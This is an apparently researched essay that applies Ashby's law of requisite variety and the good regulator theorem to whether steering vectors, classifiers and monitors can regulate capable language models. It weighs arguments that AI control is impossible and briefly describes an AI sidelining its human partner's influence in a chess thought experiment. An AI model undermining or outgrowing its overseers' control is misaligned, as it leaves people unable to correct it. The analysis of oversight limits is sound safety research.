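# Can a narrow controller regulate a capable AI model? Requisite variety and the limits of steering, classifiers and monitors

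## The argument that narrow controllers must fail

Large language models generate text a small piece at a time, and the companies that deploy them add devices to keep that text within set limits. Most of these devices are far simpler than the models. A developer might add a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal calculations so that it refuses more requests, or use a small second model to pass or block each response. Others run a monitor that raises an alarm when something looks wrong and leaves a person to decide what to do.

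Researchers in cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms keep themselves under control, have long asked whether a simple device can govern a complicated system. W. Ross Ashby, one of the field's founders, published a law in 1956 that limits what any regulator can achieve, and in 1970 he and Roger Conant added a theorem about what a good regulator must contain. Some writers on AI conclude from these two results that a controller much simpler than the model is mathematically bound to fail, however well it is engineered. Following their argument requires a rough picture of how a language model works and an understanding of two measures, variety and entropy.

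### From text to activations and back

A language model handles text as tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. For each token in the text so far, the model computes a list of numbers, usually some thousands long. These numbers are its activations. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, set out the standard arithmetic. The model is a stack of layers, and every layer updates the list h that belongs to each token in two steps:

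h′ = h + attention(the lists for this token and all earlier ones)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

In the attention step, the layer scores the tokens up to and including the current one for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the current token's list. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token's list at a time. Because each step adds to the list and never overwrites it, researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication converts the final token's list into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

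A steering vector v changes the model's activations h at a chosen layer. It is a list of numbers the same length as h, which the program multiplies by a strength α and adds to h, giving h + αv. The remaining layers work on the altered activations, and the model's stored parameters don't change. The usual way to find v, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, is to run the model on two contrasting groups of examples, average the activations within each group and subtract one average from the other.

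*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical case of steering. The researchers took a model's average activation on the items they had labelled "derail", subtracted the average on the other items and scaled the result to length one. They then added α times this vector at layer 40, at every token position, which left about half the network to process the change. They always selected the most probable next token, so any difference between two outputs came from α alone.

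Though v is fixed, its effect on the output depends on the activations it is added to and on how later layers process the sum. The effect also persists after the addition because, as Zhu and Zhu point out, later tokens draw on the altered activations through attention, and any token that changes becomes context for the rest of the response.

A classifier works outside the model, sorting prompts before the model receives them, or responses before the user does, into one of a few classes. Usually there are two, allow and block, and when the classifier blocks, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's response. A monitor watches the text, the model's actions (such as running a command or sending an email) or its activations, and outputs a flag or a suspicion score. A person or another program then has to act on that output. A common kind of monitor is a second language model that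 grades the output of the first. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) treat this kind of monitor as a regulator in Ashby's sense once somebody acts on its reports.

### Variety, entropy and the size of the gap

Variety is the number of distinguishable states something can take. A weather vane with eight positions has a variety of eight, or three bits if measured as a base-2 logarithm. The logarithm is convenient because it lets independent varieties be added. Two vanes in distant towns have 64 joint positions, or six bits.

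Entropy measures average uncertainty, weighting each state by how often it occurs. Suppose the wind blows from the west half the time and is otherwise equally likely to come from any of the other seven directions. The vane's variety is still three bits, but anyone who guesses "west" will be right half the time. Its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the eight positions, is about 2.4 bits. Entropy equals variety when all states are equally likely and is otherwise smaller.

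A 500-token response drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000 choices, or 16.6 bits, at each position. That makes 10^2,500 possible responses, or about 8,300 bits of variety. An allow-or-block decision has two states, or one bit. A judge that grades from 1 to 5 provides at most 2.32 bits per response. A steering vector that is always on at the same strength has only one state, so its variety is zero bits.

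The figure of 8,300 bits is a loose upper bound, because nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. Claude Shannon estimated that a letter of printed English carries about one bit of information, compared with 4.8 bits if all 27 symbols (the letters and the space) were equally likely. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar estimate per token by running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model over 925 Reddit stories and recording the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The result was 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits. At that rate, 500 tokens carry about 1,850 bits, which is still an overestimate because the model's prediction errors raise the average.

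Chatbot output is more predictable than fiction. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. (An entropy of b bits per token gives a branching factor of 2 to the power b.) In models of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, alignment tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into a well-behaved assistant, cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2, at the start of a response. If the branching factor stayed at 1.2 for all 500 tokens, the total entropy would be only about 130 bits.

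That last figure applies to one prompt at a time. Across all users' prompts, the entropy of the responses is larger by exactly the amount of information that a response carries about its prompt. For example, a program that always picks the most probable token has zero entropy on any one prompt but still writes a different answer to almost every question. The variety of a model's behaviour therefore has no single correct value. The choice of value makes little difference to the argument, because 130 bits is still far more than one bit.

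### The argument in four premises

A regulator is whatever responds to disturbances so as to keep outcomes acceptable, and a disturbance is anything that varies and would push outcomes out of bounds if nothing answered it. A narrow channel is a route of intervention that can carry few distinct actions compared with the behaviour it has to govern. In those terms the argument runs:

1. A regulator can remove no more variety from outcomes than it has itself.
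2. A narrow channel carries far less variety than the behaviour of a capable model.
3. Keeping a model's behaviour acceptable means removing that variety.
4. A good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, and a narrow controller is not a model of a language model.

Therefore narrow controllers cannot regulate capable models.

Premises 1 to 3 support this conclusion by counting. Premise 4 is a separate argument for it, based on what a regulator has to contain, and needs no figures. Anyone who wants to reject the conclusion has to find a fault in both arguments.

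The first premise is Ashby's law of requisite variety. With variety in bits, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states the law as V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R), where V(E) is the variety of the system under regulation, V(R) is that of the regulator, and V(E′) is what remains in the outcome. An allow-or-block filter has one bit of variety, so with the numbers above it leaves at least 8,299 of the 8,300 bits. At best it halves the possibilities, from 10^2,500 to 5 × 10^2,499, which is too small a reduction to count as regulation.

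The second premise rests on the arithmetic already given, applied to a regulator's variety, which under the law depends on how many different responses it can make to different disturbances. A steering vector may have thousands of coordinates and take far more than one bit to write down, but the coordinates add nothing to its variety. The developer chooses the vector once, in advance, and the program adds that same vector to the activations whether the user requests a poem, asks a tax question or requests malware. Choosing among eight strengths afresh for each response would add three bits.

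The third premise connects the other two. The count of 10^2,500 responses measures how much a model can do, whereas Ashby's law concerns how much variety a regulator must remove to make the outcome acceptable. Applying the law to that count requires treating nearly everything the model might write as disturbance, and defining success as reducing it to a very small set of outcomes.

The fourth premise, from Conant and Ashby's theorem, is that a good regulator must mirror the system it regulates. A fixed steering vector has no parts that correspond to a language model's states, and a filter with two classes has only two states, while the model has astronomically many. If the premise holds, it is hard to see how either could be a good regulator, even if a few interventions could control much of the model's behavior.

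### Who holds it, and how firmly

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the strongest claim. He collects impossibility results from thirteen fields, including control theory, as evidence that people cannot keep full control of advanced AI. He uses both cybernetic results. He argues that successful control requires a model of the thing being controlled, and that "people can't model superintelligent systems". He also argues, from the law of requisite variety, that a superintelligent system would need vast variety to cope safely with the real world, so nobody could narrow the range of its outputs without removing the variety that safety depends on. He concludes that general intelligences of this sort "are not controllable".

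He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. He also grants that some types of control may be possible in certain situations, but expects partial control to be insufficient in most cases. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists the same two theorems but adds that the good regulator theorem concerns optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

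Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) give the boldest recent wording of the argument in *The CASE Framework*, written for companies that run AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. They argue that the variety of what agents do grows combinatorially with the agents' number, tools and autonomy, while the variety a human mind can produce stays fixed, so "unaided human oversight fails mathematically, not managerially". They also invoke the Conant–Ashby theorem as a further requirement. They take it to mean that supervisors should work from structured summaries of what agents intend and how far they have deviated, because raw logs are no use as a model.

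The mathematics in their paper is weaker than the sentence suggests. They require that H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, H(A) is the entropy of the "agent behavior requiring regulation", and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about that behaviour that remains once the state of the oversight system is known. The right-hand side is the mutual information of A and O, which can never exceed H(O) if H(O) is an entropy like the other terms. In that case the inequality holds for every oversight system, however weak, so it cannot show that any of them fails.

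The argument depends mainly on a second inequality, which requires human variety, multiplied by an engineered gain G, to at least equal the agents' peak variety. G stands for automated triage, summaries, tiered escalation and help from other AI systems. Telukunta and colleagues therefore reach a milder practical conclusion than Yampolskiy, that people without such aids will fail and companies should build them. Their definition of H(A) covers agent variety "requiring regulation", but their later claim that agent variety grows combinatorially is about everything agents do. Only premise 3 justifies applying that claim to the variety that requires regulation.

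An informal version of the argument concerns human speed. Suppose a team supervises a very capable AI system that reports truthfully and refers every decision it is unsure about to them. As the system grows, it refers more kinds of situations, but the team can think only so fast. Unless people find a way to think faster, they lose control even though the system cooperates fully. This version of the argument fails if the number of decisions that truly need a person stays roughly constant as the system grows, or if people can convey what they want in one finite message and don't need to keep answering.

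*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the idea of a limited channel to training. It models human feedback as a channel of fixed capacity and derives a lower bound on error that more ratings cannot lower. To reach low error on more complex targets, the capacity has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of targets the feedback must distinguish. This clearly resembles premise 1, but it concerns how much people can teach a model and leaves open what a filter or steering vector can do with a trained one.

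Several authors use requisite variety without concluding that control is impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four things anyone needs to be in control. Mick Ashby's *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* combines it with the good regulator theorem and seven other requisites for a regulator that is both effective and ethical. Kumar and colleagues take their questions about judges from Ashby and report that most of the quantitative predictions they derived from the theory failed.

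Most of these writers have human overseers in mind, and none of them singles out steering vectors. But the argument also applies to automated controllers, because none of its premises depends on the regulator being a person. A filter that outputs only one bit seems even less able than a person to regulate a capable model.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research should centre on control theory, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to keep aircraft and power stations stable. Perrier objects that much alignment research consists of empirical observations about particular models, with no formal guarantee that a method will work outside the test conditions. Activation steering is one of the interventions Perrier says could benefit, because control theory offers tools to model a network's internal dynamics and design changes with predictable effects. Perrier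 calls for this analysis but does not predict that its results will be discouraging.

An exchange on the forum LessWrong showed how much calculation the argument still lacks. *The Queen's Dilemma* describes a chess game in which a human and an AI play Black together. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six, while the AI makes the other moves. If the human has told the AI to put winning above everything, its best strategy may be to box the queen in, leaving the human with the formal right to move but no influence. In a passage on related work, the post mentions that Ashby's law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems".

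A reader asked the author to "spell out how the law suggests this." The reader had found the law stated as a game in which a regulator with R responses can at best reduce D disturbances to D/R outcomes, and asked how that applied to people and AI. The reader guessed that the AI was the disturber, the human was the regulator, and a more capable AI had more available moves, and asked the author how capability relates to variety. The author's reply described people in a world full of advanced AIs, treated those AIs as the source of the disturbances, and applied the requirement to the channel through which people correct for them. It did not explain why a more capable system should present its regulator with more variety to remove.

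## The law of requisite variety and the condition it needs

The D/R rule that the LessWrong reader found comes from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby proves it for a simple game, using an assumption about the game's table. Popular accounts usually omit this assumption, as does premise 1 of the argument against narrow controllers.

### Ashby's game

Two players, D and R, have a table of letters in front of them. D picks a row first. R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*.

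| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | a | c |
| Row 2 | a | c | b |
| Row 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. R could force b or c just as reliably, since every row contains all three letters.

The game is a model of regulation. D's moves are the disturbances and R's are the regulator's responses. The table represents what the regulator has to take for granted about the world, and it determines the outcome of each response to each disturbance. R regulates well if the outcomes stay among the few that are acceptable.

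In a later table Ashby gives D nine moves and R only three:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | f | f | k |
| Row 2 | k | e | f |
| Row 3 | m | k | a |
| Row 4 | b | b | b |
| Row 5 | c | q | c |
| Row 6 | h | h | m |
| Row 7 | j | d | d |
| Row 8 | a | p | j |
| Row 9 | l | n | h |

No letter appears twice in the same column. R has to settle on one reply to each row. If D eventually plays every row, R can never limit the game to fewer than 9/3, or three, different outcomes.

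Ashby's proof goes through the table row by row. Suppose R picks the k in row 1, under γ. Column γ contains no other k, so R must switch columns to get k again in row 2. In this table, k is under α in row 2 and under β in row 3, so R can get it in all three rows. By row 4, R has used all three columns and must accept a new outcome. In any three-column table where no column repeats an outcome, one outcome can cover at most three rows.

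Counting cells gives the same result for a table of any size. Suppose the table has r rows and c columns, and R's replies lead to n different outcomes. Each outcome appears at most once per column, so it occupies at most c cells, and n outcomes can cover at most n × c rows. They have to cover all r rows, so n × c ≥ r, which gives n ≥ r/c.

This floor is a best case, and R can't reach it in the table above. Row 4 contains only b, and row 5 only c and q. None of these letters occurs in any other row, so these two rows account for two outcomes. The other seven rows need at least three more, for instance k for rows 1 to 3, h for rows 6 and 9, and j for rows 7 and 8. R's best result is therefore five outcomes. Good regulation requires enough moves, but it also requires a table in which the same outcomes recur across enough rows.

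### Bits, entropies and correction channels

If variety is in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's moves and V(E) that of the outcomes. In the nine-row table, V(D) is 3.17 bits and V(R) is 1.58 bits, so V(E) must be at least 1.58 bits. This lower limit on V(E) is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby also puts in words: "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D".

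He then proves a version for entropy, which covers disturbances that are not equally likely. Write H(D|R) for the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once R's move is known. The rule against repeated letters becomes the condition that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that for a given move by R the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof starts from an identity, since both sides equal the joint entropy of D and R:

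H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

By the condition, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E|R). That sum is the joint entropy of R and E, which can't exceed H(R) + H(E). Putting these together gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D)

The last term is the randomness in R's responses to a given disturbance. It is zero if R always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, and the floor is then H(D) − H(R). If R picks some of its moves at random, that part of its variety does not lower the floor.

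The entropy version sets a tighter limit when a controller rarely uses some of its moves. A filter that blocks one response in a hundred has two moves, so its variety is one bit, but its entropy is only 0.08 bits. Under Ashby's condition, it could remove no more than 0.08 bits per response.

The same number turns up in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon imagines a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and flips one in every hundred. An observer who can see both the original and the received digits sends corrections to the receiver over a separate channel. There are only about ten errors a second, but the observer has to convey where they are, and that takes 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second. Shannon calls this quantity the equivocation: the uncertainty about what the sender sent that remains after someone has seen what arrived. His Theorem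 10 is that a correction channel with that capacity can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and that a channel with less capacity can't. The negative half has a short proof. If x is the message, y the received signal and z the correction, then

H(x|y,z) ≥ H(x|y) − H(z)

so whenever the correction carries less than the equivocation, some uncertainty about the message is left.

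Ashby regards his law as the counterpart of this theorem. Noise corresponds to the disturbance, and the correction channel corresponds to the regulator, R. The message is "of entropy zero" because regulation aims to keep something constant. He concludes that R's capacity as a regulator can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

The comparison with Shannon makes it harder to use the law as an argument against narrow controllers. In the example, a channel of 81 bits a second corrects a stream of 1,000 bits a second, because its capacity only has to match the errors, not the whole message. By the same reasoning, a controller only has to match the disturbances, however much else the model can do.

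The parallel also has a gap. A message of entropy zero has zero equivocation, because the receiver already knows it and could write it down without listening to the line. Producing a constant output requires a correction channel only if the receiver must build the output from the noisy signal and cannot ignore it. Ashby places R under this constraint by assuming that no column repeats a letter.

### The tables that Ashby set aside

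Ashby excluded tables with repeats because they make R's game "too easy to be of interest". He had shown one a page earlier, with five moves for D and four for R:

| | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | d | a | a |
| Row 2 | a | d | a | d |
| Row 3 | d | a | a | a |
| Row 4 | d | b | a | b |
| Row 5 | d | a | b | d |

Column γ gives outcome a in four of the five rows. R can play γ unless D picks row 5, and β if D does, so two moves are enough to produce the same outcome for all five disturbances. If no column repeated an outcome, two moves would leave at least three outcomes (5/2, rounded up). If D never plays row 5, R can always play γ without looking at D's move, and needs no variety.

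Ashby comes back to such tables a few pages later and extends the law to them. The cell count shows how much difference the repeats make. Suppose a letter may occur up to k times in a column. It can then occupy k × c cells, so n outcomes can serve for up to n × k × c rows, and the floor becomes

n ≥ r/(k × c)

In bits, with K = log₂ k:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

The entropy version gains the same kind of term, in which K is the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains after both R's move and the outcome are known. Without repeats, K is zero, because the move and the outcome together identify the row.

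If one column contains the same letter in every row, k equals r and the floor drops to 1/c. This rules nothing out, since every game has at least one outcome. R can get the same outcome every time by playing that column, without seeing D's move first, whether D has nine moves or 10^2,500. A filter that can replace any response with a stock refusal has a column of this kind.

Premise 1 therefore holds for tables without repeats, but not for all tables. A regulator can remove as much variety as it has, plus K. With the figures for a 500-token response, an allow-or-block filter leaves at least 8,300 − 1 − K bits. K depends on what the filter's actions do to the responses, so nobody can work it out by counting the filter's outputs.

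K is often called passive buffering. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which turns many kinds of blows and bites into a negligible disturbance of the tissue inside. The law without K applies to his other example, a fencer without armour, who has to watch the opponent closely and meet each thrust with the right parry. Ashby grants that the world sometimes blocks enough variety for survival without any change by R, but he thinks R more often has to act as well.

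The algebra covers active defences as well as passive ones. The tortoise's shell is always there, so its repeated outcomes are in the column for doing nothing. When the tortoise pulls its head in, the repeats are in a column that R has to choose, but the count is the same. A regulator with very few moves can therefore remove a great deal of variety if one of those moves turns many different disturbances into the same outcome.

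Repeats reduce the information R needs to hold an outcome constant, but they don't help anyone who wants a different outcome each time. One of Ashby's exercises has a source of noise that produces 5 bits a second, of which only 2 reach the outcome if R keeps still. R therefore has to take in only 2 bits a second to cancel the noise. In the same exercise, somebody also wants to choose the outcome freely, at 20 bits a second, and R needs another 20 bits a second to carry out those choices. In the 3-by-3 table R could force a, b or c at will, but a player who relies on a constant column gets whatever letter is in it, which may be a bad one.

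### Criticisms of the law

The law of requisite variety is a mathematical truth, so no new device could overturn it. Ashby writes that it "owes nothing to experiment" and compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three can't. But the law alone can't show that a real regulator will fail, because somebody first has to find out what the table looks like, and that takes experiments.

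This difficulty arises when Ashby asks how far a dictator can control a country. He answers that, by the law, Hitler's power of regulation over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", and adds that the future must test whether this is true. The theorem about tables needs no such test, but the assumption that a country behaves like a table without repeats could be false. I see no reason to grant that assumption, because a curfew produces the same result, empty streets, whatever people had planned to do there.

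Another problem is that variety depends on how the observer describes the system. Ashby points out that a searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles relative to the ground, while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. Both descriptions are correct, but they give different varieties. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) builds the choice of description into the law by counting two states of the environment Y as one if they don't need different responses. A successful regulator X must never be in the same state for two different states of Y, so H(Y|X) = 0 and therefore H(X) ≥ H(Y).

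This version needs no exception for repeated outcomes, because the definition of Y already merges them. If one response is acceptable in every situation, Y has a single state and its entropy is zero. The hard part is now counting the states of Y, but the count isn't arbitrary, because once people have decided what a regulator is for, which situations need different responses is a matter of fact. It would be a mistake to count every wording of a response as a separate disturbance when the only concern is whether the response contains malware.

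Another of Ashby's exercises uses the law to infer the variety of the disturbances from the capacity of the controller. A ship's telegraph can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty positions each second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, so the variety in the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten it can't normally exceed that rate. The sea has far more states than 6.3 bits a second could describe, but hardly any of the differences between them require a different turn of the wheel. When a narrow controller works, that is evidence that few situations needed distinct responses, or that its actions led many different situations to the same outcome.

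Many restatements of the law go well beyond what Ashby proved. The best known is that a controller must be as complex as the thing it controls. *Special Operations Forces* (Norman and Bar-Yam, 2016), a paper on military organisation, uses a milder version, in which a system that meets more distinct situations must have more behaviours to achieve the desired outcomes. Ashby's proof supports this only where distinct situations need distinct behaviours. The proof also doesn't compare the regulator with the whole regulated system. The formula in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* makes that comparison by replacing the variety of the disturbances with the variety of the regulated system, which is how the 8,300 bits enter the argument.

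"Complex" is misleading too, because variety in the law means the number of available moves. A classifier with billions of parameters that can only allow or block has one bit of variety, the same as a light switch. Variety is also necessary but not sufficient for regulation. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam stress that a regulator with a different response for every situation may still choose the wrong ones.

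Bar-Yam and his co-authors also object that counting states ignores their scale, which is roughly how many parts of a system take part in a behaviour. Norman and Bar-Yam illustrate this with the human body. Muscle fibres have to pull together to move a limb, which gives them a large effect but little independence. Immune cells act separately and in many different ways, but each has only a local effect. Comparing the two systems' total numbers of states would not explain why the immune system can't catch a baseball or why muscles can't kill a bacterium.

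Eight two-way switches illustrate the trade-off. If they move independently, they have 256 joint positions, or eight bits, all at the smallest scale. If a rod makes them move together, they have only two positions, or one bit, but that bit is present at every scale from one switch to eight. Summed over the scales, the total is eight bits in both cases. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam require this equality of any good measure of complexity and call it the sum rule. They then prove a stronger form of Ashby's law, in which a system that matches its environment must have at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale. For example, an army of ants may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings but still be unable to move a large object if the ants don't coordinate.

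The criticism helps the case for narrow controllers less than one might expect. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) observes that a system can deflect small impacts such as raindrops without a specific response to each, and that Ashby's law doesn't distinguish these from impacts that do need one. This is true of the law in its simplest form, but Ashby makes the same point with his tortoise example, and the term K allows for it. The multi-scale law is also stricter than Ashby's, because a regulator has to pass a test at each scale instead of one test overall.

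It does help to show what is wrong with the count of 10^2,500 responses. Whether a response contains working instructions for an attack depends on hundreds of tokens together, while most differences in wording involve only a few. A filter that replaces the whole response makes only a one-bit decision, but that decision applies to all the tokens at once, which seems to be the scale at which the harm occurs.

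### What a system can do and what it will do

Ashby's V(R) counts the moves available to the regulator R, including any it never makes. Chin and colleagues introduce the terms intrinsic variety, for what a system can do, and effective variety, for what it will do in operation. In their example, a heating system could warm a room in a blizzard, but its owner has set it never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues hold that the law applies to effective variety.

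Ashby's two versions of the law fit this distinction fairly well. The number of columns in the table is intrinsic variety, and it limits what any strategy could achieve. H(R) depends on how often R makes each move, so it is closer to effective variety. A classifier whose threshold is so high that it never blocks anything has one bit of intrinsic variety and no effective variety. The same is true of a monitor whose alarms nobody acts on.

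But Chin and colleagues, unlike Ashby, also use "variety" for capacity in general, including heating power, speed and reach. In Ashby's sense, a boiler with an on-off switch has one bit of variety however powerful it is. A bigger boiler changes the table, because "on" now warms the room on nights when it used to stay cold. A controller of an AI model can fail because it has too few moves or because its moves don't have the right effects, and these failures need different remedies.

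They apply the idea mainly to people and organisations that use AI, and much less to devices that restrain a model. AI can increase what a system is able to do, for example by letting people who can't program write software, but it can also reduce it. They cite trials in which people who had worked on fractions with an AI assistant solved 57% of the test problems once the assistant was gone, against 73% for people who had never had one. At the payments company Klarna, an AI assistant took over two-thirds of customer-service chats and the company reduced its staff, but it later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. They also worry about humanity's dependence on a few similar models. Three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025, so many organisations could fail at once and in the same way.

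AI also adds to the disturbances that existing institutions face. Chin and colleagues mention courts that have to check fabricated evidence, which takes much less effort to produce than to expose, and a research archive that received more machine-written papers than its moderators could handle. They write that, in the extreme case, AI might introduce more variety than any human system could cope with.

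The archive's response is a good test of that fear. It stopped considering review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere, rather than hiring enough moderators to judge every paper on its merits. It now rejects all unreviewed papers of those kinds under one rule, however many arrive and however much they differ. As a result, it turns away some good papers along with the bad.

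## What has to be held constant, and which actions can do it

Ashby counted regulation as successful if it kept a system within a set of acceptable states, whereas premise 3 treats keeping a model's behaviour acceptable as the same task as removing its variety. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he gives the example of a mouse trying to escape from a cat. The mouse may turn its head, warm up or even lose an ear and still count as a living mouse. People decide, for practical reasons, which of its possible states count as living, and the mouse survives if it is in one of those states when the encounter ends.

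Ashby applies the same test to machines. A water bath might have to stay between 36 and 37°C, and an autopilot has to keep an aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll within limits. In each case, the regulator succeeds if the outcome stays within a set of acceptable outcomes, no matter which of them occurs.

### Exact behaviour, narrow behaviour and acceptable behaviour

The argument against narrow controllers conflates three aims. A developer may want a model to produce one particular output, to produce fewer different outputs, or to keep its outputs within an acceptable set. A rule such as "no instructions for making malware" serves the third aim, so it leaves the model free to vary its outputs within that set.

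Suppose a model has 1,000 possible outputs, all equally likely, and ten of them are harmful. A regulator can only pass an output or block it, and blocking replaces the output with a stock refusal. Before the regulator acts, the variety of the outputs is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits.

If the regulator has a correct list of the ten harmful outputs, it can replace those with a refusal and pass the rest. This succeeds completely but barely reduces the variety of outcomes. The 990 harmless outputs and the refusal are all still possible, so the variety is log₂ 991, or 9.95 bits. (The entropy is 9.93 bits, slightly lower because the refusal is ten times as likely as any single harmless output.)

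Other policies for the same regulator give very different results:

| Policy | Harmful outputs that get through | Harmless outputs lost | Different outcomes | Variety in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| Block the 10 harmful outputs | 0 | 0 | 991 | 9.95 |
| Block 200 outputs that include all 10 | 0 | 190 | 801 | 9.65 |
| Block 500 harmless outputs | 10 | 500 | 501 | 8.97 |
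| Block everything | 0 | 990 | 1 | 0 |

Blocking 500 harmless outputs removes one bit of variety but prevents no harm. Blocking every output holds the outcome constant, but nobody would want to use the model.

The amount of variety a filter removes doesn't measure its power either. If 990 of the outputs were harmful and ten were harmless, the same device with a correct list would leave eleven outcomes, or 3.46 bits. It would remove 6.5 bits instead of about a hundredth of a bit, but it would still make the same one-bit decision and succeed completely.

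All of this is consistent with the law of requisite variety. Under the law's strict form, which applies to tables without repeats, two moves against 1,000 disturbances must leave at least 500 outcomes, and the acceptable set here has 991 members. The law rules out success only when the acceptable set is smaller than the minimum number of outcomes. For the 10^2,500 possible responses of 500 tokens, fewer than half would have to be acceptable. The strict form doesn't apply to a filter anyway, because blocking sends every response to the same refusal.

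Premise 3 holds for the first aim. If a payment agent has to send an exact sum to a specific account, a filter can stop a wrong payment but can't turn it into the right one. A controller that must be able to produce any one of the 1,000 outputs on demand needs 9.97 bits to choose among them. The argument therefore works against a narrow channel that has to specify what a model writes, but not against one that only has to exclude some outputs.

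Control theorists who work on text generation tend to set the second kind of task. Earlier safety filters used control barrier functions, conditions that stop a system from crossing the edge of a safe region. According to *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), such filters can keep generation in a region free of toxic text but let it come arbitrarily close to the edge, where a small modelling error could matter. The paper's filter also enforces a margin. At any moment, it permits only the inputs u that satisfy a single inequality of the form a·u ≥ b, which together form a half-space. However many numbers u contains, the inequality restricts only one weighted sum of them.

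Singh and colleagues prove that generation which starts with enough clearance never loses it, and clearance improved in their simulations on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models). The proof assumes some conditions on the model and the toxicity classifier, and its guarantee covers text that the classifier scores as toxic, which may differ from text that people would find toxic. But staying clear of the boundary is a much more modest task than the one in premise 3, because generation can take any path that does so.

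### Shells, parries and fewer options

Ashby's tortoise and fencer both keep their essential variables, the quantities their survival depends on, within limits. The tortoise's shell passively blocks disturbances, as tree bark and a seal's blubber do, and the fencer actively counteracts them.

The fencer's case is a problem for premise 3 because good regulation makes most of the fencer's behaviour more varied. Stance, grip and the position of the sword all change with the opponent's moves. Ashby points out that information flows freely to these non-essential variables, while the fencer's blood volume stays within normal limits, much as if there had been no duel. An observer who measured only the variety of the fencer's movements could not tell how well the defence was going.

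A filter that issues refusals is somewhat like the shell, because it only blocks. The guardrails in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) are closer to the fencer, because they detect when an AI agent is heading for an unsafe outcome and correct its action. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In simulated driving, online shopping and work as an AI assistant, they did better than flag-and-block systems on both safety and task performance. Training them requires a simulator that reports reliably whether an outcome was safe, which is hard to build for many kinds of work, and each guardrail covers only the safety specification it learned.

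Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, pointed out that another option is to reduce the variety the regulator faces. In 1979 he called the general approach "variety engineering". *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?* (Schwaninger and Ott, 2023) describes it as a combination of attenuation, which reduces variety, and amplification, which increases it. A company in a complicated market can attenuate the market's variety by serving only some groups of customers, and amplify its own by hiring more sales staff or improving its information systems.

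Schwaninger and Ott use an example from Beer, in which a factory takes clean water from a river and discharges dirty water downstream. An authority policing the factory has to deal with a virtually unlimited range of things the factory might do. Beer's solution is to swap the two pipes, so that the factory draws its water from below its own outflow and suffers from any pollution it causes. Schwaninger and Ott estimate that this cuts the factory's variety to roughly one, because clean discharge becomes the only sensible option.

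They present this as an ideal case that may not work exactly as described, and the estimate does look too optimistic, because a factory could install a purifier at its intake and keep polluting. Still, the authority gains a good deal of control without hiring more inspectors.

Attenuation for AI agents usually means restricting their permissions. The effect can be large because options multiply. In Schwaninger and Ott's example, a catering business chooses among four options for each of eleven aspects of its design, which gives 4^11, or about 4.2 million, possible designs. Fixing four of the aspects in advance leaves 16,384 designs, a cut from 22 bits to 14. A developer who denies an agent access to the internet, email, payments and software installation makes the same kind of cut.

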